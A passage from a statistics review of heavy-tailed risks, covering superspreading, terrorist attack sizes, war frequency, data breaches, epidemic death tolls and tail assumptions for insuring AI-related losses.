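The choice is not only between a negative binomial and a power law. Faddy and Pettitt used a family of distributions that contains both the Poisson and the negative binomial. In their model infections accumulate one at a time, and after n infections the next one arrives at rate a(n + b)^c. With c = 0 the rate is constant and the count is Poisson. With c = 1 the rate rises in proportion to n + b and the count is negative binomial. A value of c above 1 gives a longer tail, because each infection speeds up the next by more than it would in a negative binomial. (Growth can then be so fast that the count becomes infinite in finite time, so they rescaled the probabilities to add up to one.)

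They fitted the family to COVID-19 clusters in ten settings, with 11 to 38 clusters in each. A Poisson distribution was adequate for households, and the negative binomial was adequate for elderly care, food processing plants, parties, religious gatherings, schools and sport. The negative binomial was not adequate for large shared accommodation, meals and workplaces, where the estimates of c were 1.24, 3.97 and 3.34. A discrete power law did about as well as their model for shared accommodation and workplaces, but no better than the negative binomial for meals. The clusters came from scientific and media reports, so they have the same selection problem as Wong and Collins's events. They also include later generations of infection, so they do not measure the offspring distribution directly. The result is still more useful than a single conclusion about the whole pandemic, because it links the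 longer tail to particular settings.

Faddy and Pettitt also doubt that extreme value theory applies to epidemic clusters, because the theorem on maxima describes the largest values from samples of equal size, and cluster sizes are not such values. This is a fair criticism of Wong and Collins's fits to the Fréchet distribution. It applies less to their analysis of events above a threshold, which does not require samples of equal size, although their threshold of six infections is low for a theorem about the far tail.

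Other alternatives have thinner tails than the negative binomial. Craddock and colleagues propose two. In the first, patients are either ordinary or superspreaders, who are b times as infectious. In the second, ordinary infection continues at a steady rate, and separate events, such as weddings, each add a Poisson number of infections. The researchers compared these with the Poisson and negative binomial models on daily case numbers, and for a given disease the same model consistently came out best across different time series. Both proposed models can produce a second peak in the offspring distribution, far from zero, which a negative binomial cannot. But both combine Poisson counts with fixed means, so their tails fall faster than any exponential. An analyst who chose one of them because it fitted the bulk of the data well would forecast a smaller worst case than with the negative binomial.

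*Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* (2021) describes a similar comparison for data from Hong Kong, India and Rwanda, using several distributions of infectiousness instead of the gamma. Based on this paper, Wegehaupt and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong distribution can distort the estimated mean and variance, more so when overdispersion is strong.

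This work makes it likely that the negative binomial understates the largest events in some settings, but it does not establish an exponent between 1 and 2.

### What the tail changes for policy

With either tail, a small k means that a few people cause most transmission, and measures aimed at the places where they infect others reduce transmission more than restricting everyone equally. The most common recommendation in the papers that Wegehaupt and colleagues reviewed was to ban large gatherings and limit the number of people indoors.

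The tail determines how much such a limit achieves and where to set it. In the table above, preventing all infections beyond the 50th in each event removes 8% of the infections from superspreading events under the negative binomial and 24% under the power law. A limit of 200 removes almost none under the negative binomial but 12% under the power law. A government that assumed the negative binomial could reasonably leave concerts and conferences unrestricted and concentrate on restaurants.

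Tracing contacts backward, from a patient to the person who infected them, is also more useful when the tail is heavy. A random patient is more likely to have caught the disease from someone who infected many people than from someone who infected one. On average, the source infected E[N²]/E[N] people, which equals 1 + R + R/k for a negative binomial. With the SARS values this is 12.8, whereas tracing forward from a random patient finds an average of 1.63. If β were between 1 and 2 up to the size of the largest gatherings, E[N²] would depend mainly on those gatherings, and finding one source could uncover hundreds of cases.

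Wong and Collins illustrated the case for targeting with a simulated population of 1,000 people who had ten contacts each on average. The number of contacts had a power-law tail in one version and an exponential tail in the other. Isolating everyone with more than ten contacts brought R below 1 only in the power-law network, even though it meant isolating about a fifth of the people there and half in the exponential network. The simulation leaves out biological differences in infectiousness and assumes that health authorities know who has the most contacts. They rarely do, but they can identify kinds of places, and based on Faddy and Pettitt's results, large shared accommodation, restaurants and workplaces should have priority.

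## Terrorist attacks: estimating the chance of one as deadly as 11 September 2001

Wong and Collins had about sixty superspreading events, too few to estimate a tail exponent precisely. The RAND-MIPT terrorism database is much larger, with 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749. The next deadliest in the database, a set of coordinated truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500.

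Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether that gap makes the New York attack an outlier, or whether the smaller attacks already implied a fair chance of one that size. They removed that attack from the data before fitting their models, so it could not influence the estimate of its own probability.

### The calculation and its weak point

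Suppose n attacks kill at least u people each, and the sizes above u follow a power law with exponent β. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills x or more is approximately

P = 1 − exp[−n (x/u)^(−β)]

The term inside the exponential is the expected number of such attacks. With n = 994, u = 10 and x = 2,749, a small change in β has a large effect on that number.

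| β | Chance that an attack with 10 or more deaths has 2,749 or more | Expected number in 994 attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 in 1,480 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 1.4 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 4,560 | 0.22 | 20% |

An error of 0.1 in β multiplies or divides the expected number by (x/u)^0.1, which is 1.75 here. This factor grows as we extrapolate further, and would be 2.2 for an attack ten times as deadly.

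The maximum likelihood estimate of β is the reciprocal of the Hill estimate from the previous section:

β̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

The standard error of β̂ is about β̂/√n. For whole numbers such as deaths, replacing u by u − ½ in the formula for β̂ makes the estimate more accurate. Clauset and Woodard estimated β at 1.4 from 994 attacks, which gives a standard error of 0.044 and a 95% interval from about 1.31 to 1.49. Across that interval, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the New York attack falls from 47% to 21%. This range is wide even if we assume that the power law holds and starts at ten deaths.

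The estimate depends on where the power law starts. If the power law with β = 1.4 began at a single death and covered all 13,274 attacks, the estimated chance would be 18%. But that model fits the many small attacks better than the large ones. It implies that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, whereas the true share was 7.5%.

### Choosing and testing a power law

A straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, though analysts used to rely on it. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all starting at 15, and all three plots looked roughly straight. The slope of the line can also give the wrong exponent. When they fitted a straight line to a histogram of 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with β = 1.5, the slope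 implied β = 0.5, and so an infinite mean instead of a finite one. The fit reported an error of only 0.1, although the estimate was off by 1.

Their replacement has three steps, and Clauset and Woodard built on it.

The first step chooses the threshold. For every candidate u, the analyst fits β to the events of size u or more and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions:

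D(u) = max |S(x) − F(x)| over x ≥ u

Here S(x) and F(x) are the observed and fitted shares of those events that are no larger than x. A threshold that is too low or too high widens the gap between them, so the analyst picks the threshold u with the smallest D. In simulations designed to be difficult, the method located the threshold well once about 1,000 events lay above it.

The next step is to test the fit. A computer generates thousands of artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above u and resemble the real data below it. It then fits a power law to each one, estimating the threshold again, and records its D. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that fit worse than the real one, and Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or below. For terrorism, p was 0.68 in their data and 0.40 in Clauset and Woodard's longer record. A high p-value only means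 that the data are consistent with a power law. With 100 values or fewer, the test could not rule out a power law even when the data were exponential.

The last step compares the power law with other distributions. For each event, the analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the fitted power law to its probability under the fitted alternative, then adds up the results. A positive total favours the power law. Chance can produce a small total of either sign, so the analyst uses a second p-value, from a method by the economist Quang Vuong, to judge whether the total is far enough from zero to trust. For terrorism, this test ruled out an exponential tail (p = 0.01), but not a lognormal (p = 0.78) or a stretched exponential (p = 0.44), whose survival function falls like e^(−λx^b) with b below 1. Of the 24 datasets that Clauset and colleagues examined, from blackouts to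 book sales, only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* supported a power law and none of the alternatives.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the answer

The best-fitting β gives a single probability without showing how uncertain it is. To estimate that uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples from the recorded attacks as if they were the full population.

1. Draw 13,273 attacks at random from the record without the New York attack, allowing repeats.
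2. Choose the threshold and fit β on this new sample.
3. Compute the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths under that fit.

They repeated this 10,000 times, took the average as their estimate and used the spread for a 90% interval. They ran the whole procedure once with the threshold fixed at ten deaths and once with the threshold chosen anew in each sample. They then fitted the two alternative tails above ten deaths. For 2012–2021, they put the New York attack back into the data and assumed 400, 2,000 or 10,000 deadly attacks a year, where 2,000 was roughly the 2007 level.

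| Tail model | 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 2012–2021, 400 a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold 10 | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated | 35% (18–67%) | | | |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The interval became more than twice as wide when the threshold was allowed to vary. The threshold was nine or ten deaths in about half of the samples, but four or five in 15% of them, where the average β was only 1.21. Both results are possible because the data curve slightly.

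Clauset and Woodard concluded that the New York attack was not an outlier, since even the lognormal model gave an 11% chance of an attack that deadly. They would have called it an outlier only if the chance were below 1%, so the claim is modest, and most of their checks supported it. The Global Terrorism Database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism and lists 38,255 deadly attacks for 1970–2007, gave an estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. The power law failed the goodness-of-fit test on those data, perhaps because deaths are often reported in round numbers. The evidence was weaker for attacks in rich countries, where the estimate was 3% with a threshold chosen by the algorithm and 23% with one fixed at ten deaths.

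### Does the tail bend beyond fifty deaths?

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published six comments alongside "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events". The most damaging objections concern the threshold.

Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case but can also take other shapes. They too left out the New York attack.

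| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Shape ξ (90% interval) | Chance of an attack like New York, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 9% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.50) | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.25) | about 0 |

A power law with β = 1.4 has ξ = 0.71, which lies outside all three intervals. Judged by the mean-excess plot, the usual diagnostic, a threshold of ten deaths was too low and one of 100 was high enough. Reich and Porter ask whether 853 attacks are comparable to the one on New York. They draw an analogy with rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most wet days but tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms provide little information about the worst floods.

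Mohler (2013) gave a reason the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule might choose too low a threshold. The gap between two cumulative distributions must shrink towards zero in the far tail. If neither the data nor the model puts more than 5% of attacks beyond some size, the gap there cannot exceed 0.05, however badly the model fits. The choice of threshold therefore depends mostly on the fit to medium-sized attacks. Clauset and colleagues knew of this insensitivity and had tried a reweighted distance, which gave very similar results in their simulations. But Mohler showed that the insensitivity could matter for real data. Among attacks with explosives, a power law that becomes steeper at 80 deaths fitted better than a single power law, and lowered the chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York from 37% to about 4%. However, he picked the break by eye, and only 43 attacks lay beyond it.

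In their 2013 rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard argued that flexible models can overfit as the threshold rises and the sample shrinks, and that only the power law had published mechanisms to explain it. They conceded that there was no settled way to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes. Reich and Porter themselves found the power-law estimate much less sensitive to the threshold than their own, but this is partly because the power law has only one parameter, which limits how well it can adapt to the data.

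Leaving out the New York attack also lowers the estimate of ξ more at high thresholds. Restoring it would raise a Hill estimate by about 0.005 at a threshold of ten deaths and by roughly 0.08 at a threshold of 100, where it would be one of only 34 attacks. Removing the largest event is reasonable in a test for outliers, but it makes the tail look thinner at high thresholds than it does in the full record. The near-zero estimate in the last row should not be taken literally. There is still fairly good evidence that the tail falls off somewhat faster than a power law, which suggests that the power-law figures of 30% to 35% are somewhat too high.

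The intervals can also miss the true value more often than their nominal level implies. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) simulated data with a known answer and checked how often the nominal 90% bootstrap interval contained it. Coverage was close to 90% or higher in four of six settings. It fell to 71% when the true distribution was generalized Pareto and the algorithm chose the threshold, because the algorithm tended to choose too low a threshold and too heavy a tail. It was 64% when the data combined real small attacks with large ones drawn from a power law and the threshold was fixed. Each sample had 1,000 attacks, far fewer than the real record, so the actual shortfall may be smaller.

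### Independence and constancy

Clauset and Woodard treat the size of each attack as an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. They take the good fit as support for this assumption, but Schoenberg (2013) points out that sizes can follow a power law almost perfectly whether or not the events are independent. Earthquake sizes do, for example, even though earthquakes come in clusters.

Attacks also cluster. White (2013) cites several studies in which self-exciting models, where each attack temporarily raises the rate of further ones, described hijackings and insurgencies well. But as noted earlier, clustering has little effect on the chance of a catastrophe if the mean number of attacks stays the same. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about 1,650 in a decade would kill ten or more people, and with β = 1.4 the chance of at least one as deadly as the New York attack is 47%. If the number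 of attacks killing ten or more followed a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and k = 1, the chance would be 39%. It is lower because clustering puts more of the attacks in decades that would have had a catastrophe anyway.

Uncertainty about the average rate of attacks is a bigger problem. The database lists 180 deadly attacks for 1999 and 3,555 for 2006, and much of the rise came from Iraq and Afghanistan. In the table of forecasts, going from the low to the high frequency raises the power-law forecast from 12% to 94%, a far larger change than any from switching tail models. Mohler tried to narrow the range with a model in which the rate of attacks varies but tends to return to a long-run level. He forecast 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths for 2012–2021, which favours the middle scenario.

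The calculation also ignores dependence between attack sizes, which could distort the estimate more. A group that acquires a new weapon or aim may make all its later attacks larger. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) combines self-exciting attack times with a discrete version of the generalized Pareto distribution for sizes, which at least allows for clustering.

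The distribution has probably changed over time too. Gill (2013) notes that home-grown terrorism declined sharply in Western Europe after groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof disappeared, while it became common in places where it had been almost unknown. The database also changed. Before 1998 it covered mainly international attacks, and those thirty years contain only 12% of the events, with an exponent β of 0.92. Clauset and Woodard used these events alone to estimate a 48% chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York, and took this as a sign that the risk had not changed much. But an exponent of 0.92 with a threshold of one death and an exponent of 1.4 with a threshold of ten are unlikely to describe the same process.

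White illustrates the danger with the assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on the record would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. Extrapolating from those forty years in 1902, the forecaster would have expected about five in the twentieth century, when there was one.

### What happened in 2012–2021

No attack in the forecast decade killed as many as 2,749 people. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi recruits at Camp Speicher in June 2014, which killed an estimated 1,100 to 1,700 people. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, after the forecast period, killed about 1,200.

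This outcome does little to distinguish the models. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the lognormal gave an 81% chance of no attack as deadly as 11 September over the decade and the power law gave 54%, so the absence of one favours the lognormal by a factor of only 1.5. Terrorism was more frequent in the middle of the decade than in 2007. At 10,000 attacks a year, the factor would be 6.4, which is stronger evidence but still not decisive. A largest attack of Speicher's size is not surprising either, since with 1,650 severe attacks and β = 1.4, the deadliest kills fewer than 1,700 people 29% of the time.

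Whether the forecast event occurred depends on how a terrorist attack is defined. Schoenberg had warned that it can be hard to tell where one attack ends and the next begins, or whether an event is terrorism or war. In August 2014 the Islamic State attacked the Yazidis around Sinjar, and by most estimates several thousand people died. Anyone who counts this as one terrorist attack could say that the forecast event occurred.

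### How long must a peace last?

The longest-running dispute about quiet periods concerns wars. There have been few very large wars since 1945, and scholars including Steven Pinker have argued that war is in decline. Pasquale Cirillo disagrees in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), arguing that large conflicts are normally so far apart that a few decades of relative peace are not statistical evidence of a decline. He and Nassim Taleb also argued in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) that a long peace does not necessarily indicate lower risk. Their chapter in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) covers conflicts over the whole common era, allows for unreliable casualty figures, and finds that the time until the next very large conflict does not depend on when the last one occurred.

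Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, put numbers on the problem. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths from 1,000 to the 16.6 million of the Second World War. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths fitted a power law with β = 0.53. With so low an exponent the mean would be infinite if world population did not limit the deaths. (The next section deals with losses that have such a limit.)

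Clauset called a war large if its battle deaths put it in the top quarter, which meant at least 26,625 deaths. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939 and five from 1940 to 2003, so the rate fell from one every 6.2 years to one every 12.8 years. He then simulated other histories by keeping the actual starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the record. In 62% of these simulations, some stretch of 64 years had five large wars or fewer, so a peace like the one after 1940 would be common even if the underlying risk had not changed.

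The 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the record, which is the right comparison if people noticed the peace first and looked for reasons afterwards. Someone who already had a reason to expect a change around 1940, such as nuclear weapons or the United Nations, could test only the 64 years in question. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in those 64 years would be about 10%. This is mild evidence of a change, and the difference from 62% shows how much the conclusion depends on when the hypothesis was formed.

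The choice of exposure also matters. Dividing deaths by world population makes almost any record show a decline, because population has grown so much. Clauset objects that this treats growth in Canada's population as if it should make a war in Yemen deadlier. But using absolute numbers assumes that a world with many more people and states should produce wars at the same rate as before.

Clauset extended his simulations beyond 2003 to see how long the post-war peace would have to last to become statistically significant. With large wars continuing at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years, it took about another 100 years. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. Including civil wars would add data, but they have different causes and, as *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) also finds, fewer very large events. Clauset cautions that his results rule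 out only a dramatic decline in war, so a smaller one could still be real.

If catastrophes arrive at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), which drops below 5% only when T exceeds about 3/λ, or three times the average interval between them. Clauset's model produces a war as deadly as the Second World War about once in 161 years, so the chance of seeing none stays above 5% for nearly 500 years. For an attack as deadly as the one on New York, the power law with β = 1.4 implies an average interval of about 105 years at the average frequency of deadly attacks in 1968–2007, so the chance of seeing none takes over 300 years to fall below 5%. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, it takes 47 years.

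Counting smaller attacks can show sooner whether a policy has worked, but mainly whether it has made attacks less frequent. If governments halved the number of attacks, the count of those with ten or more deaths would probably show it within a few years. A change in how often attacks escalate is harder to detect. If governments made escalation less likely and β rose from 1.4 to 1.5, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York among 994 attacks with ten or more deaths would fall from 32% to 20%, a large benefit. To detect that change at two standard errors, an analyst would need about 1,700 attacks with ten or more deaths before it and as many after, but the whole forty-year record has only 994.

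## Data breaches and the insurance of AI losses

Data breaches, in which someone steals or exposes personal records, seem to have an infinite mean, like the wars that Clauset studied. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) studied 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. The largest probably exposed more than 90 million identities held by the retailer TJX. Above about 70,000 identities, the number lost per breach followed a power law with β = 0.7 ± 0.1.

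### What an infinite mean does to an average

When β is below 1, the largest of n power-law values grows like n^(1/β), which is faster than n, and the total grows at the same rate. With β = 0.7, doubling the number of breaches multiplies the typical total by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7 (2.4 to 3.2, given the error of 0.1 in β). The average breach size therefore rises by about 35% with every doubling and never converges, so a longer record would make breaches look worse even if security stayed the same.

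The largest breach also keeps about the same share of the total as events accumulate, whereas in a thin-tailed record that share shrinks towards zero. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) points out that with β = 0.7, the largest breach should be about 0.43 times as large as all the others combined, however long the record is.

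This is bad for insurers, who collect similar risks so that good and bad luck cancel. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes a common perception that independent cyber risks are suitable for pooling even when their tails are heavy. Suppose n firms share their losses equally. For a large x, the chance that each firm's share exceeds x is

P(S/n > x) ≈ n P(X > nx) = n^(1−β) P(X > x)

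If 100 firms share their losses, each firm's chance of a bill above x falls by a factor of ten when β = 1.5 but rises by a factor of four when β = 0.7.

The power law cannot hold for arbitrarily large breaches, though. If it did, the largest of 100 breaches above 70,000 identities would have a median size of 85 million identities, and the largest of 10,000 would have a median size of 61 billion, several times the number of people alive.

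### Is the mean really infinite?

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) studied 2,253 American breaches between 2005 and September 2015 in *Hype and heavy tails* and reached a different conclusion. They fitted the whole range of breach sizes rather than only the tail. Of more than 20 distributions, only the log-normal, which has a finite mean, passed their goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level. The number of breaches per day followed a negative binomial distribution. They found no trend in size or frequency over the ten years, even among breaches of 500,000 records or more.

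They also explain why others saw a sharp rise. One security company's figures implied that the number of exposed records had risen by 282% in a year. When they simulated their own model, which has no trend over time, 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons showed a rise that large.

Researchers disagree about the distribution partly because they disagree about missing data. On logarithmic axes, the distribution of breach sizes bends below about 70,000 identities. Maillart and Sornette attribute the bend to unreported small thefts, since criminals controlled millions of home computers and almost none of the resulting thefts were in the database. Edwards and colleagues treat the bend as real and consider the power-law tail indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal, but they acknowledge that their curve departs from the data above one million records.

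Even a finite mean can be hard to estimate from data. For malicious breaches, their fitted log-normal has a median of 3,141 records and a mean of about 680,000. Half of that mean comes from breaches of more than 147 million records, which is larger than any in their data. Under the fit, about one malicious breach in 1,900 is that large, and their data contain only 781 malicious breaches. The sample average would therefore usually be far too low, much as it would be with an infinite mean.

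Edwards and colleagues forecast a 16.2% chance of a malicious American breach of at least 130 million records, the size of the largest in their data, in the three years from 15 September 2015. In that period Yahoo disclosed thefts from 500 million accounts and then from one billion, which it later revised to three billion, and the credit bureau Equifax disclosed the theft of data on more than 140 million people. Even if we count Yahoo as one event, the forecast implied only a 1.4% chance of two or more breaches of that size. A power law with β = 0.7, applied to the roughly 50 American breaches a year above 50,000 records, gives a 12% chance. The outcome favours the heavier tail, although breaches may also have become larger over time.

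Insurers cover the cost of a breach, which need not be proportional to the number of records. Edwards and colleagues compared a flat cost of $201 per record with a model in which the cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76. Three years of breaches would cost between $8.9 billion and $179 billion at the flat rate, and between $3.9 billion and $19.9 billion under the other model. The choice of model also changes the tail. If β is 0.7 for records, it is 0.7/0.76, or 0.92, for costs under the second model, and the error of 0.1 in the value for records gives a range of 0.79 to 1.05. The mean cost is finite only if β for costs is above 1, so we cannot tell whether it is.

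Studies that fitted monetary losses directly also disagree. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly had an infinite mean, regardless of business sector. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. But Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found that losses reported in complaints to the French Gendarmerie had a finite mean, which they regard as necessary for insurability. Both results could be right, because people who complain to the police probably differ from the companies in commercial loss databases.

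### Losses that have a ceiling

Many losses with an apparently infinite mean have an upper limit. A company cannot lose more records than it holds, and an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. If the limit is far above every observed loss, the data look like an unlimited power law, and a standard fit gives an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied a four-step repair to data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. Let Y be the number of deaths in an epidemic, L a lower limit and H the ceiling, which they set at the world population of 7.7 billion.

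1. Replace each Y with Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). This Z has no upper limit, because it goes to infinity as Y approaches H.
2. Choose a threshold and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, with shape ξ and scale σ, to the values of Z above it.
3. Convert the fitted distribution back to deaths, which can no longer exceed H.
4. Calculate the mean of the converted distribution. Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean, because it depends on events that the sample does not contain.

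With c = σ/(Hξ), the shadow mean is

E[Y] = L + (H − L) × e^c × c^(1/ξ) × Γ(1 − 1/ξ, c)

where Γ(a, c) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(a−1) e^(−t) from c to infinity.

The transformation hardly changes the data. The Black Death, the largest event in the table at 137.5 million deaths, moves by less than 1%. But the extrapolation now bends down before it reaches 7.7 billion.

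Cirillo and Taleb chose a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which 25 epidemics reached. They estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and σ at 1.17 million. This ξ corresponds to β = 0.62. For epidemics above the threshold, their shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. When they include the smaller epidemics, the overall mean is 7 million, compared with a sample average of 4.9 million.

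These figures seem inconsistent. With ξ = 1.62 and σ = 1.17 million, the formula gives about 57 million deaths for an epidemic above the threshold. It gives 20 million only if we first multiply σ by 0.347^1.62, where 0.347 is the share of epidemics above the threshold. That adjustment makes the fitted tail apply to all epidemics. If it was used, 20 million is the overall mean, and the sample average is too low by a factor of about four rather than 1.4.

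The shadow mean for epidemics above the threshold is less sensitive to the ceiling H, which the analyst chooses, than to the uncertainty in ξ. Halving H lowers the mean by 24%, and dividing it by ten, as we might if a disease could only spread through one region, lowers the mean by 60%. Moving ξ from one standard error below its estimate to one above, with σ held fixed, raises the mean from 14 million to 147 million.

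The historical data are doubtful too. Estimates for the Plague of Justinian run from 25 million to 100 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data in which each figure varied at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics missing. In the first set ξ stayed above 1, and the second also pointed to an infinite mean. They report that the findings hold for the lowest and highest estimates too. But random errors of 20% are small compared with a fourfold range, and the real errors may not be random, because chroniclers may all have exaggerated. The table also treats unfinished epidemics as complete. It lists COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, which is below the threshold, but the reported total later passed seven million.

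Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution describes the same 72 epidemics as well as a power law does. When he raised the threshold, the estimate of β rose too, as expected for a log-normal but not for a power law. Simulated log-normal data also reproduced the plots that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite mean. But for the 21 largest epidemics, he could not reject the power law.

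This objection changes the expected number of deaths only modestly. Corral's log-normal has a finite mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive, so the log-normal needs a ceiling too. Limiting deaths to 7.7 billion reduces its mean to about 14 million. The corrected calculation from Cirillo and Taleb's fit gives 20 million. Both the 14 million and the 20 million are around three or four times the sample average.

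A ceiling is safest when it comes from outside the data, as world population does. Wheatley and colleagues instead estimated one from the data breaches themselves. They studied 619 breaches above 50,000 records from 2007 to April 2015, from all countries, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the logarithms of the 50 largest sizes. A negative ξ implies a maximum, and theirs was about 200 million records, growing by half over the next five years. Below it, they estimated that β had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. (Edwards and colleagues found no such trend, but they had only American data.)

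Wheatley and colleagues estimated that a data breach in 2015 could expose at most 224 million records. The thefts from Yahoo in 2013 and 2014 had already exceeded this ceiling but were not yet public. Raising the ceiling to three billion would make the average large breach about five times as large. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) also found that the tail was getting heavier, this time for hacks of American firms, and reported that a truncated power law and a log-normal both described it well.

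### Borrowing a tail for AI losses

Insurers of AI losses have almost no claims data to fit a loss distribution to. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes using the distribution of a comparable process instead, and describes two ways to do so.

One way is to start with the losses of the system that the AI replaces, T, and add a small probability ε of an extreme failure with loss Z:

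P(loss > t) = (1 − ε) P(T > t) + ε P(Z > t)

One way is to give Z a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a generalized Pareto, and have experts choose ε and ξ. The other is to assume that the AI has the same distribution as the system it replaces and re-estimate the parameters as data arrive. If a goodness-of-fit test then rejects the distribution, the analyst switches to a heavier-tailed one.

Perrier illustrates this with an imaginary delivery business. AI takes over demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery, and each stage gets a small chance of a bad failure. In one version of the simulation, adopting AI lowers the chance that the total cost or delay exceeds 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. These results follow from parameters Perrier assumed, so they are not evidence about real AI systems.

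The example also shows how easily an assumed tail can be wrong. Perrier intends the 2% of forecasts that fail to have extreme errors, but draws those errors from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 3.7. The errors of ordinary forecasts have a standard deviation of 10, so their average absolute error is about 8, and the supposedly extreme errors are usually smaller.

In the far tail, the first term of the formula becomes negligible, leaving ε × P(Z > t), and both of these factors are borrowed or assumed. The table shows how much the result depends on which hazard the exponent is borrowed from. It assumes that 100 AI incidents a year each cost more than $1 million and that costs above that level follow a power law. The exponents are among those that *Infinite-mean models in risk management* cites for other hazards.

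| Source of the borrowed tail | β | Chance of at least one loss above $1 billion in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses, low estimate | 0.6 | 80% |
| Cyber losses, high estimate | 0.7 | 55% |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | 0.9 | 18% |
| Bank operational losses, highest of eight business lines | 1.2 | 2.5% |

A borrowed exponent is reasonable only if the same mechanism produces the large losses. Maillart and Sornette trace theirs to the sizes of organisations. The share of organisations larger than S falls roughly like 1/S, and the largest thefts grow like S^1.3, which together give an exponent of 1/1.3, or 0.77. If criminals use AI to steal customer records, they face the same organisations with the same stores of data, so borrowing this exponent makes sense. (Even here the mechanism is uncertain, since Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of American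 universities and the size of their breaches.)

If a model gives faulty medical or financial advice, the size of the loss depends on how many people use the model and how long the fault goes unnoticed. There is no reason to expect such losses to have the same tail exponent as the number of records stolen in data breaches. Using another hazard's tail exponent for AI losses is also unsound if that hazard has a different maximum possible loss, if its losses are measured in records and the AI losses in dollars, or if many of its events went unrecorded. In any case, the frequency of incidents should come from the AI system's own record of use, because a tail exponent contains no information about frequency.

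Insurers also cannot spread this risk across regions and industries when organisations everywhere use functionally identical AI systems, as Si (2026) points out in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*. A tail fitted to separate breaches at separate companies does not include these dependent losses, which can affect many organisations at once.

An insurer may not have to rely on a borrowed tail exponent for long. If the true exponent were 1.2, about 23 independent losses above the threshold would be enough to put the estimate two standard errors from the borrowed value of 0.7. Thousands of small claims would not improve the estimate, and they could let a distribution with the wrong tail pass Perrier's goodness-of-fit test.

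### What insurers will cover

The Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives, reports that more than 90% of the businesses it surveyed think they need AI insurance, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums. Firms that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident tend to be more interested, so an insurer that charged everyone the same price could attract the riskiest customers.

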